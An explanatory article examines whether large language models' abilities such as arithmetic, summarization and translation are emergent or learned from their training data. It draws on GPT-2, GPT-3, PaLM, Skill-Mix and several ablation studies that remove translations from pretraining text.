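# Abilities nobody trained for: the claim that they emerge, and the objection that they were in the training data

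## The claim and the objection

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. These models can also translate between languages, add numbers, write computer programs and answer questions about what a character in a story believes. Nobody set these skills as training goals, at least not in the ordinary sense, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this.

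Some call such abilities emergent because they appeared without anyone training for them. Others raise the training-data objection: the web is full of translations, worked sums and stories about mistaken people, so a network that learns to predict this text has been trained in translation, arithmetic and reasoning about other minds, whether or not anyone intended it. The two sides disagree partly about what was in the data and what effect it had, and partly about what "trained" means.

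### Predicting the next token

Text enters a language model as tokens, short strings that are often a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Much of the early argument was about OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a GPT-3 token covers about 0.7 of a word on average.

The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Training runs the model on real text, checks how much probability it gave the token that actually followed, and changes its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, also called parameters) to raise that probability slightly. No human has to label anything because the text already contains the right answer, which is why *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) classes next-token prediction as self-supervised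 learning.

The quantity that training drives down is the loss: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability of the actual first token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. Take three tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. If more training lifts the middle probability to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.54. A loss of zero would mean that the model foresaw every token with certainty, which real text does not allow.

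The formula doesn't refer to any task, but skill at a task can lower the result. Suppose a web page contains the line 312 + 459 = 771, and suppose for simplicity that 771 is one token. A model that has learned only that a three-digit number belongs there, and spreads its probability evenly over the 900 candidates, has a loss of 6.8 at that token. If it also gets the leading 7 right, 100 candidates remain and the loss falls to 4.6. Getting the final 1 as well lowers it to 2.3, and getting the whole sum lowers it to nearly zero. So getting better at addition lowers the loss even if the model can't yet produce the whole sum. The effect on the average loss is small, though. If such a line appeared once in a million tokens (an invented rate), perfect addition would lower the average by less than 0.00001.

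Researchers rarely judge an ability by the loss. Brown and colleagues, for instance, marked a sum as correct only if the model produced the exact answer. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) looked at six tasks on which small models scored near chance. They found that the loss on the correct answers improved with size even while the scores stayed flat.

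### Stages of training, and what "zero-shot" counts

Pretraining is the long run of next-token prediction on raw text that produces a base model. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix. The rest was a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

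The chatbots that most people know are base models that have gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions with good responses, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for correct solutions. People choose the tasks used in post-training, so the claim that nobody trained for an ability is easiest to defend for a base model. Even there, it has become harder to defend. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that the makers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo, three families of models with public weights, included instruction data in pretraining.

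To test a base model, researchers write the task into the prompt, the text the model continues. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction or a question. In a few-shot test, solved examples come first, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, whose prompts could run to 2,048 tokens. Neither test changes the model's weights. When the examples improve the answers, this is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues chose the term to leave open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

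"Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples of the task. The pretraining text may still contain thousands of them, and the training-data objection concerns only those examples.

### The claim

Bommasani and colleagues, a large group at Stanford University, wrote that emergence means a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They described its history in three steps. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to do a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, they also stopped designing the features the algorithm worked on, such as the patterns to look for in an image. With models like GPT-3, whole functions appeared that no one had planned. The group's main example is in-context learning, which they call "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained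 for nor anticipated to arise".

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei wrote that emergent abilities are "not explicitly specified by the trainer of the language model", who specified "only" next-word prediction (his quotation marks). *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a survey of the term, reports that other researchers have used it in this way for numerical understanding, analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and the formation of internal "world models".

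The claim is only that no one constructed the behaviour; the data may still have held something to learn it from. In Bommasani and colleagues' own history, behaviours are induced by learning from data. On a much stronger reading, an ability counts as emergent only if the training text offered no basis for it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, find no evidence for emergence in this stronger sense.

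"Emergent" also has another common meaning, which comes from work on scale. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition is about how scores change with model size, so an ability can meet it whether or not developers trained for it on purpose.

The two uses of "emergence" diverged early. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, objected that Bommasani and colleagues had really defined a self-organizing system. He took emergence to be a qualitative change that comes from varying a quantity, as when ice melts in rising heat, and Wei and colleagues later adapted his definition. People still confuse the two uses, partly because the same examples illustrate both. In figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite for three-digit addition, a model with six billion parameters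 got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The jump is emergence in the sense of scale, but it doesn't explain how the largest model came to get 80% right. Wei and colleagues briefly address that question when they add that such few-shot tasks "are not explicitly included in pre-training", which objectors dispute.

### Three grades of the objection

An objection of this kind would not apply to some cases of emergence in physics. Krakauer and colleagues mention quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure because of the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, a property nobody designed, taught or selected for. By contrast, they class language models as "knowledge-in" systems, which draw large amounts of structured information from an existing environment. They note that people often say "trained" or "learned" instead of "emergent" when describing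 such systems. The objection can take stronger or weaker forms.

The most direct version of the objection is test leakage, meaning that the benchmark's own questions, perhaps with their answers, were in the training data. If the model is reproducing what it memorized, its score does not measure the skill, and there is no ability that needs explaining.

Training on the test task is a milder objection. It means that the training data contained many questions similar to those on the test, in exam papers, exercise sheets and pages of questions and answers, but not the test questions themselves. The term comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who use it for any practice that brings knowledge of the test into the training, and who insist that it is not malpractice. The ability may well be real in this case, but it is no longer surprising, and a model that had such training cannot be fairly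 compared with one that did not.

The broadest version of the objection also concedes the most. People perform tasks as they write for their own purposes. A journalist, for example, may quote a French minister and then translate the quote into English. Predicting such passages well lowers the model's loss, so pretraining teaches the task incidentally. OpenAI's researchers had already proposed this idea, called implicit supervision, with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Someone who holds this view can accept that the ability is real, that no one planned it and that it astonished the people who built the model. The remaining dispute is whether an unintended training signal counts as training.

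A single score can owe something to all three.

### What each would mean for one sum

Suppose a base model is given the question "What is 312 plus 459?" and continues with 771. In a similar real test, GPT-3 correctly answered 80.2% of 2,000 random three-digit additions when the prompt included solved examples.

If test leakage explains the answer, then 312 + 459 = 771 appeared somewhere in the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them. With both numbers between 0 and 999, there are a million possible questions. To answer 80% of them from memory, a model would need about 800,000 stored sums, or about half as many if it can swap the order of the numbers. Finding 17 of 2,000 suggests that the training data contains only about 8,500 of the million in the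 forms searched. However, the search would have missed sums written in columns and printed addition tables.

Wrong answers are also evidence about whether the model is calculating or remembering. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which in this sum would give 761. That is a common mistake in calculation, and there is no particular reason to expect it from a failure of memory.

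Training on the test task could explain a model's score on addition even if the line 312 + 459 never appeared in the training data. Worksheets with thousands of other sums would be enough, especially if they shared the test's layout of a question followed by its answer. Researchers would therefore have to search for the form of the exercise rather than these two numbers. A data ablation would be stronger evidence: train the model again without the pages of exercises and see whether the score falls. This is difficult at the scale of GPT-3. When Brown and colleagues discovered a bug in their filter for leaked tests, they could not retrain the model because of the cost.

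Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a less demanding method to compare models. They give all the models the same further training on the task, then test them again. Suppose one model can add and another cannot. If the gap closes after both are trained on the same addition problems, unequal earlier training probably explains it, although the further training might also raise a weak model to a level that the other reached in a different way.

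Implicit supervision does not require exercises. Invoices, election results and household budgets are enough, since each lists parts followed by a total, and a model that can add will predict the total better. Researchers have no specific string to search for in this case, so they have to look for patterns. They can check whether the model adds better with numbers that are common in its training text than with rare ones, and whether data attribution, which estimates the documents that most affected an answer, leads to budgets and tables. They can also check whether the skill survives if the developers remove the totals from the text and train again.

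The last of these tests would be the most informative, but it also exposes a weakness in the objection. Any such ablation leaves some text with numbers in it, and an objector can always reply that the skill came from that text. Unless objectors say in advance which text would have to be removed for the skill to disappear, no experiment can prove them wrong. Those who call addition emergent should likewise say how much relevant text would have to be found in the data before they stopped calling it that.

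## GPT-2 and the argument that predicting text teaches every task

In 2019 OpenAI's researchers turned the idea of implicit supervision into a general argument and tested it with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They argued that a model that predicted text well enough would have to perform the tasks that people perform in text. But if predicting text trains a model on all of these tasks, calling its abilities "untrained" may mean little.

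### A task as a string of text

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, starts from the usual way of describing a task in machine learning. A translation system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given an English one. A system that performs several tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might call for a translation or a summary.

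Engineers often made a network's output depend on the task by building the task into the network, for example with a separate module for each task. But language can also specify the task. A translation exercise becomes one sequence made up of the words "translate to french", the English text and the French text. A reading test becomes an instruction to answer the question, a document, the question and the answer. Once everything is text, p(output | input, task) is the probability of the later tokens given the earlier ones, which a language model already computes.

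### The shared minimum

In a translation example with 20 tokens of instruction and English text followed by 10 tokens of French, supervised training scores the model only on the French, which people have marked as the answer. Next-token prediction scores it in the same way on all 30 tokens. The supervised objective is therefore the language-modelling objective restricted to part of the sequence. Radford and colleagues conclude that the global minimum of the language-modelling objective is also a global minimum of the supervised one.

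This follows from how the loss works at a single position. On average, the loss there is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, meaning how often each token follows that context. A model that gets the true probabilities everywhere therefore has the lowest possible average loss on any selection of positions, including the 10 French tokens, even if nothing in training marks them as the answer. The same model would also be optimal for every other task in the text.

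Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting", because it assumes neat sequences with the task spelled out. In preliminary experiments with such sequences, sufficiently large models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with supervision. Web pages are messier. For example, a writer who quotes a sentence and then translates it rarely announces the task first. The researchers speculated that, even on web text, a model with enough capacity would learn to work out which task a passage demonstrates, and to perform it, because that helps to predict the passage.

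### How well GPT-2 did

To test the speculation, they collected the pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. After cleaning, this gave slightly over eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models on this text, the largest being GPT-2, and gave them standard tests with no further training.

The CoQA test consists of a document followed by a conversation of questions and answers about it. GPT-2 continued the text after the last question and scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. People score 89, and the best trained system was close to that. Radford and colleagues examined GPT-2's answers and found that it often used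 simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

Summarization gave weaker scores but more direct evidence about the mechanism. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after news articles. People online write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short summary. The researchers then took the first three sentences GPT-2 produced and measured their overlap with a human summary. GPT-2's average score of 21.4 barely beat the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article, and fell far short of the 31.6 for the article's first three. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score dropped to 15.0. Nobody had marked those characters as an instruction, so GPT-2 must have learned from web pages what tends to follow them, as the argument predicts.

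GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset exactly right after seeing a few example questions and answers in its prompt. Systems that could look things up got 30 to 50%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions and said he got 17 right, though that count generously included three. The smallest of the four models did no better than the 1% scored by a program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. GPT-2 got 63% right on the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

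The researchers also tested translation between English and French. They searched the training text for copies of the tests and found that these had raised the scores slightly. They judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance to be far from usable in practice. In these 2019 results, scores rose with model size even though the training text was the same, which fits the idea that the text contained what was needed to learn the tasks but the smaller models could not learn it.

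### What a rare skill is worth

A rare skill, like the addition in the earlier example, hardly affects the average loss, but a model may still learn it because the savings add up over training. For example, an ability might matter for one token in 100,000 and save 2 nats there (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). A model saves that much by raising the probability of the right token from 10% to 74%. The average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats, too little to notice on a training curve. Over a trillion tokens, though, the ability matters 10 million times and saves 20 million nats.

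The larger figure can mislead because the total loss also grows with the length of the text, so the saving remains an equally small share of it. But a longer text gives the model more chances to learn the skill. A model that lacks the skill predicts worse than it could at 10 million points, and at each one training adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would help. Whether the skill develops also depends on how much of the network's capacity it needs and what else the network could use that capacity for.

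There is another reason not to judge by the average. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that most of the loss is unavoidable, since human writers could have continued in many ways. They use a formula that other researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the part that no model can remove. For a model with 70 billion parameters, going from 100 billion training tokens to a trillion lowers the loss from about 2.04 to 1.87, or by 8%. The part above 1.61 falls from 0.43 to 0.26, or by 38%.

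Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in this excess. Their example is an old puzzle sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that is split evenly between councilmen and demonstrators incurs an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when it has to choose. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them incurs this loss often. GPT-2 resolved 70.7% of 273 such puzzles, seven percentage points more than the previous best system.

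### Where the argument stops

Only a perfect predictor reaches the shared minimum, and no real model predicts perfectly. Even GPT-2 underfitted its training text, and its predictions were still improving when training stopped. A finite model has to trade accuracy on some tokens for accuracy on others. In the 30-token example, suppose that one model has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token on the first 20 tokens and 2.0 on the 10 French tokens, while another has 2.8 and 2.3. Their total losses are 80 and 79 nats, so the second model is better at next-token prediction even though it is worse at translation.

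The argument also doesn't apply to prompts unlike any text in the training distribution, because the loss depends only on contexts that occur there. Two models could both reach the minimum loss and still continue such a prompt in completely different ways. When a model responds sensibly to one, the explanation has to come from how neural networks generalize, and this is where those who call abilities emergent have their strongest case.

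Finally, a perfect predictor would predict what people write next, which isn't always the right answer. If 30% of the pages that answer some question get it wrong in the same way, a model that minimizes the loss gives that wrong answer a probability of 30%. When asked for the largest American state by land mass, GPT-2 answered California with 59% confidence. We can't tell from the answer alone whether it had learned this from pages that call California the largest state because of its population, or was simply a weak model.

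A clearer case is LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right. Most of its mistakes were plausible next words that could not have ended the sentence. Nothing in the passage indicates that only one word remains, so an ideal predictor of ordinary text would make some of the same mistakes. When Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words such as "the", which rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose to 63.2%.

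### Combinations that no document shows

An objector could accept all these limits and still maintain that a model can do only what its training text demonstrates. One reply is that the text can't contain every combination of skills that a model handles. Arora and Goyal built a theory on this idea. They assume a large set of basic skills, such as resolving a pronoun, following a "because" or knowing what a permit is. Understanding each passage of text requires several of these skills, drawn at random. They count a model as understanding a passage if it can answer simple multiple-choice questions about it, and they assume that its errors on those questions track its excess loss. They define competence at a skill as the share of correct answers across all the passages that require it, and competence at a pair of skills as the share across passages that require both.

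Skills mix at random, so each one appears in a wide range of passages, and a model that fails on only a small share of passages can't be failing badly at many skills. To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal halve the loss and join passages two at a time. Each joined passage has twice as many chances of an error, but errors are half as common, so the share of passages with errors stays the same. The guarantee that held for single skills at the original loss now holds for pairs.

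Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss. One tenfold increase therefore takes a model from single skills to pairs, a second takes it to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills, so a larger one trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most sets of eight. There are more than 10^27 such sets, and 10^13 tokens can include examples of at most a tiny fraction of them.

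Under this theory, the training text implicitly supervises the basic skills but need not also show their combinations. The theory rests on strong assumptions, including that skills mix at random, which real skills do not. It also takes the fall in loss as given, so it doesn't explain how a network learns to combine skills, and it predicts competence only on text from the same distribution as the training text. An objector could fairly add that understanding a passage that combines eight familiar skills is hardly a new ability.

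### Skill-Mix

Producing text that combines an unusual set of skills is harder than understanding it. *Skill-Mix* (2023), by Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tests whether chatbots can produce such text. It uses 101 skills from logic, rhetoric, literature and related fields, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping. The test draws k skills and a topic at random and asks for a short text on that topic, at most k − 1 sentences long, that illustrates all the skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example.

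One draw combined the topic of duelling with four skills: self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is mostly true to a particular case) and everyday physics. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and considers his victory as certain as an object's fall. He reasons that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer was one sentence over the limit, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check. When the researchers answered questions with four skills themselves, they needed more than seven minutes for each.

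Yu and colleagues then estimated how often such combinations occur in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. After they removed the 17 commonest skills, a skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences on average and a topic in at most 0.22%, and there were at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of passages for a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

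0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

The table compares these estimates with the share of combinations on which GPT-4 got full marks. The estimates for two to four skills use the same formula. The strict marking leaves out the common skills and gives no credit for a skill the answer mentions by name.

| Skills combined | Full marks, ordinary marking | Full marks, strict marking | Expected passages per combination, at most |
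|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

GPT-4 could have seen every combination of up to four skills. With five skills, at most 7% of the combinations occur anywhere in the training text, yet GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least five in every twelve of its successes used a combination absent from that text. With six skills, nearly all of its successes did. The study found no similar evidence for any other model.

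The result for five skills is fragile. Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption only for pairs, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text. If five-skill combinations were twice as common in that text as estimated, the gap would disappear. The sample was also small. The researchers marked 100 combinations at each level and seem to have used the same ones for the strict marking. If so, only about 39 of the five-skill combinations would have been free of common skills, and 12% of those is about five successes. The six-skill result is based on even fewer successes, but six-skill combinations would have to be about 80 times as common as estimated to account for it.

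The results are hard to credit to next-token prediction alone, because all the models had gone through post-training and each combination counted as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks. GPT-4 also did the marking, with spot checks by the researchers, although human markers disagreed with one another about as much as they did with GPT-4. The six-skill results would still be hard to explain as copies of existing passages.

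### The order in which skills appear

If models build complex skills by combining simpler ones, they should learn the simpler ones first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

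The order was similar across models. Copying and easy pronouns came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, with harder reasoning and most composites last. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Amber, trained mostly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained largely on code, had a correlation of 0.87. The order therefore seems unlikely to depend on a few particular documents, though it could still reflect patterns common to all large collections of text.

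Liu and colleagues compared a composite task with its parts in 76 cases. In 54, models learned the composite no earlier than either part. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three they learned it before both. The agreement between models also depends on how one defines learning a task. When the researchers defined it as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlation fell to about 0.5. They suspect that a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task.

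Scores on composite tasks that ended in spelling a word backwards, such as translating "hola" to "hello" and writing "olleh", mostly stayed at zero throughout training. People seldom write such strings, so someone who attributes models' abilities to their training data would expect this. But models also process text as tokens rather than letters, which makes reversing a word difficult however many examples they were trained on.

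## Translation

Translation is a good test of the training-data objection because researchers can count the translations in a training text and train another model without them. The question first came up with GPT-2, which could translate a little between English and French even though its makers had removed the non-English pages from its training text.

### GPT-2 and 10 megabytes of French

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with example pairs, each made up of an English sentence, an equals sign and a French sentence. The prompt ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign, and the researchers took the next sentence GPT-2 produced as its translation. They described all their tests as zero-shot, but this one was few-shot because the prompt contained examples.

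They scored the results with BLEU, a standard measure of how far a translation overlaps with one by a human translator:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also appear in the human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. B, a penalty for short output, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation and less than 1 otherwise. If the human wrote "the minister said on Friday that she would resign" and the system wrote "the minister announced on Friday that she would resign", then eight of nine words match, as do six of eight two-word sequences, four of seven three-word sequences and three of six four-word sequences. The BLEU score is therefore 66, even though the two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, because a single sentence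 with no four-word match would score zero. Scores from different test sets or translation directions are not comparable.

GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating English into French, slightly worse than word-for-word substitution using a bilingual word list that an earlier program had worked out by itself. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several systems built to learn translation from separate English and French texts, though the best such system scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attributed the better result to GPT-2's strength in English, since in that direction it had to write English and only read French.

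The researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate French at all. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, or 0.025%. Earlier work on learning translation without translated sentences had typically used about 500 times as much French.

Radford and colleagues had filtered out non-English pages, but an English page can quote French. They printed several examples from the training text. One page quoted a Canadian politician's post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and translated it as "Lie lie and something will always remain". Another quoted someone who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". Passages like these would supply the implicit supervision, but the researchers did not count them or test what they contributed.

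Foreign text is common in supposedly English collections. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six of them. OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, had about 2.5 million French tokens and 6.4 billion English ones, roughly in line with OpenAI's figure of 10 megabytes of French in the original. C4, a much larger collection that its makers had filtered to keep only English, still had an estimated 406 million non-English tokens.

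Blevins and Zettlemoyer then took models trained on such collections and tested them in about 50 languages. They measured how well the models predicted missing words and labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, but did not test translation. For one model, RoBERTa, the amount of a language in the training text correlated with labelling accuracy at about 0.6, and mattered more than how similar the language was to English. The correlation was weaker for two other models, partly because they could not represent some scripts properly. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that these models were not performing zero-shot transfer to new languages, since the training text had already included those languages. They did not retrain a model without the foreign text, and doubted that anyone could remove all of it from a collection this large.

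### Thirty million translations in PaLM's training text

PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters, translated much better than GPT-2. Its 780 billion tokens of training text included many languages, but nobody had deliberately added translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined that text for "incidental bilingualism", passages that happen to contain two languages.

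The researchers first used a program to label the language of every token. They counted a passage (a document or part of one, up to 2,048 tokens long) as bilingual if it had at least ten consecutive tokens in English and at least five consecutive tokens in one of 44 other languages. Of all passages, 1.4% were bilingual, and most of these did not contain translations. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, 20 had translations and 20 had looser connections, such as a summary or a paraphrase. Another 55 had unrelated text in the two languages, foreign names and references, or people switching languages in conversation, and the other five were errors.

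To find translations automatically, Briakou and colleagues split each bilingual passage into sentences and used a network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences that mean the same thing in different languages get similar numbers. They paired each sentence with its closest match in the other language and kept the pairs that matched closely enough. At least one such pair appeared in 0.34% of all passages. They reported over 30 million pairs in total, but their counts by language add up to about 28 million, including 6.6 million for French and 5,333 for Gujarati. The method can't detect translations of single words or phrases, so it would have missed "parfum".

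Briakou and colleagues trained a translation system from scratch on 3.3 million French–English pairs from PaLM's training text, and it scored 37.3 BLEU into English. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection of translations scored 38.1. PaLM's training text therefore contained, by accident, a translation dataset about as good as one assembled deliberately. This is strong evidence that PaLM had the opportunity to learn translation from its training text, though it doesn't show how much PaLM's ability depended on these pairs.

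The researchers also found four kinds of label just before translations on real pages: the language's English name ("French:"), its own name ("Français:"), a code ("FR:") and the word for translation ("Traduction:"). These labels were rare. "French:", the kind most researchers use in prompts, appeared 415 times among the millions of French pairs.

When they used these labels as zero-shot prompts for the full PaLM model, the language's own name raised the average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares sequences of letters. This was mainly because PaLM answered in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. The new labels did not improve translation into English, and with five examples in the prompt they made no difference in either direction.

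As with "TL;DR:" and GPT-2's summaries, the label brought out an ability that the usual prompt had partly hidden. But it also worked for languages in which the search had found no labels, raising the score for Arabic from 20.0 to 50.9. PaLM may have generalized from other languages, or the Arabic word may have made it more likely to continue in Arabic.

### Training again without the translations

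Briakou and colleagues also ran data ablations, training smaller versions of PaLM, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on samples of its training text. They first replaced the examples that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the text, with other bilingual examples. Next they replaced all bilingual examples with text in a single foreign language, and finally replaced all non-English text with English. The table has the average zero-shot BLEU scores from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

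| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| No non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations from the training data cut the smaller model's score by 59% and the larger model's by 8%. The larger model trained without translations also scored far higher than the smaller model trained with them.

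The figures for the larger model are uncertain. It scored slightly higher without any bilingual text than when only the translations were missing, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Both models trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one. Because the tools make mistakes, each ablation removed most but not all of one kind of text.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in models with 1.35 billion parameters. The team trained separate models on English with French, English with German and English with Spanish, using equal amounts of each language. About 2% of the documents were bilingual. When the models were tested with five examples in the prompt, removing these documents from the training data cut the average score over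 six translation directions from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, a fall of 56%.

They then restored different kinds of bilingual document separately. Translations made up only 14% of the bilingual documents, or about 0.3% of the whole text. They came largely from doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and travel sites. Restoring them brought the average back to 20.2. Documents that mix languages without translating were five times as common, but restoring them raised the average only to 12.4. (The averages that Shao and colleagues report are up to 1.4 points lower than their six separate scores imply, but the pattern is the same either way.)

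The English–German model trained without bilingual documents often failed to switch languages. It answered in German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Otherwise it mostly returned English. Its German was also less exact. For example, it translated "kids" as the German word for "family" in a sentence about a man who is a hero to his kids and his wife.

Other abilities hardly changed. Most scores on tests of understanding and reasoning in the four languages moved by less than two points, some up and some down. These small changes are limited evidence, because several scores were near chance to begin with and had little room to fall. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, for example, the models got between 48% and 56% right. Many of the tests also need only one language at a time. Tests that ask questions in one language about a passage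 in another provide better evidence. On one that required answers in the language of the passage, the average score was 21.7% with bilingual documents and 23.2% without. On another that required answers in the language of the question, the average fell from 30.4% with bilingual documents to 27.5% without.

Shao and colleagues also checked, for 3,000 sentences, whether the model's internal representation of each sentence was closest to that of its translation. In a middle layer, this was true for 93.7% of sentences in the model trained on everything and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual documents. For single words, the figure dropped from 68.7% to 55.1%. The second model had learned to match sentences across the two languages even though almost none of its training text contained both. It might have used names, numbers and words that look alike in both languages, but none of these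 is an example of translation. This is better evidence for emergence than the translation scores are.

### The same sentences, together or apart

Removing translations also removes the sentences in them, so an ablation can confuse the effect of the pairing with the effect of having less text. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, separated the two. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text, to which they added Indonesian and Chinese sentences in different arrangements. In one version each sentence stood next to its English translation. In another, the English sentences were still there but in random order, so that a sentence and its translation were far apart. These are the zero-shot BLEU scores for Indonesian:

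| Text added | Indonesian to English | English to Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Foreign sentences only | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Foreign sentences and translations, far apart | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Foreign sentences and translations, side by side | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Only sentences placed side by side with their translations helped the model translate into Indonesian. For translation into English, it learned a fair amount from unpaired sentences and about twice as much from paired ones. As with GPT-2, translating from a foreign language seems to need less demonstration than translating into it.

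A model could also learn to translate in only one direction. Qorib and colleagues ended the training of one model with translations from English into Indonesian only. It scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 in the other, where the model with no added text scored 1.5. Someone who can translate in one direction can usually manage something in the other, so the model had apparently learned only the direction in the examples. However, this training came at the end and may have overwritten earlier abilities. When the researchers put the translations at the start of training instead, the model lost the ability to translate once it moved on to other text.

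The same dependence appeared in text that nobody had arranged. In the training data of the model without added translations, some of the Chinese and Indonesian words checked appeared within 2,048 tokens of their English translations, and others never did. The model translated the first group correctly more often. This links the ability to particular accidental pairings, even in a model that translated very badly overall.

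### Scarce data and larger models

In all the ablations at around one billion parameters, translations make up a tiny share of the text but account for more than half of the ability to translate. At eight billion parameters, however, Briakou and colleagues' model trained on "English" text alone scored 17.3 when translating from the four European languages, higher than the 12.5 that their smaller model scored when trained on all the text.

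One explanation is that a larger model learns more from rare examples. The filters left some foreign text in the training data, and the larger model may have made better use of it, much as GPT-2 seems to have done with its 10 megabytes of French. If so, the training-data objection still holds, but it relies on very little data.

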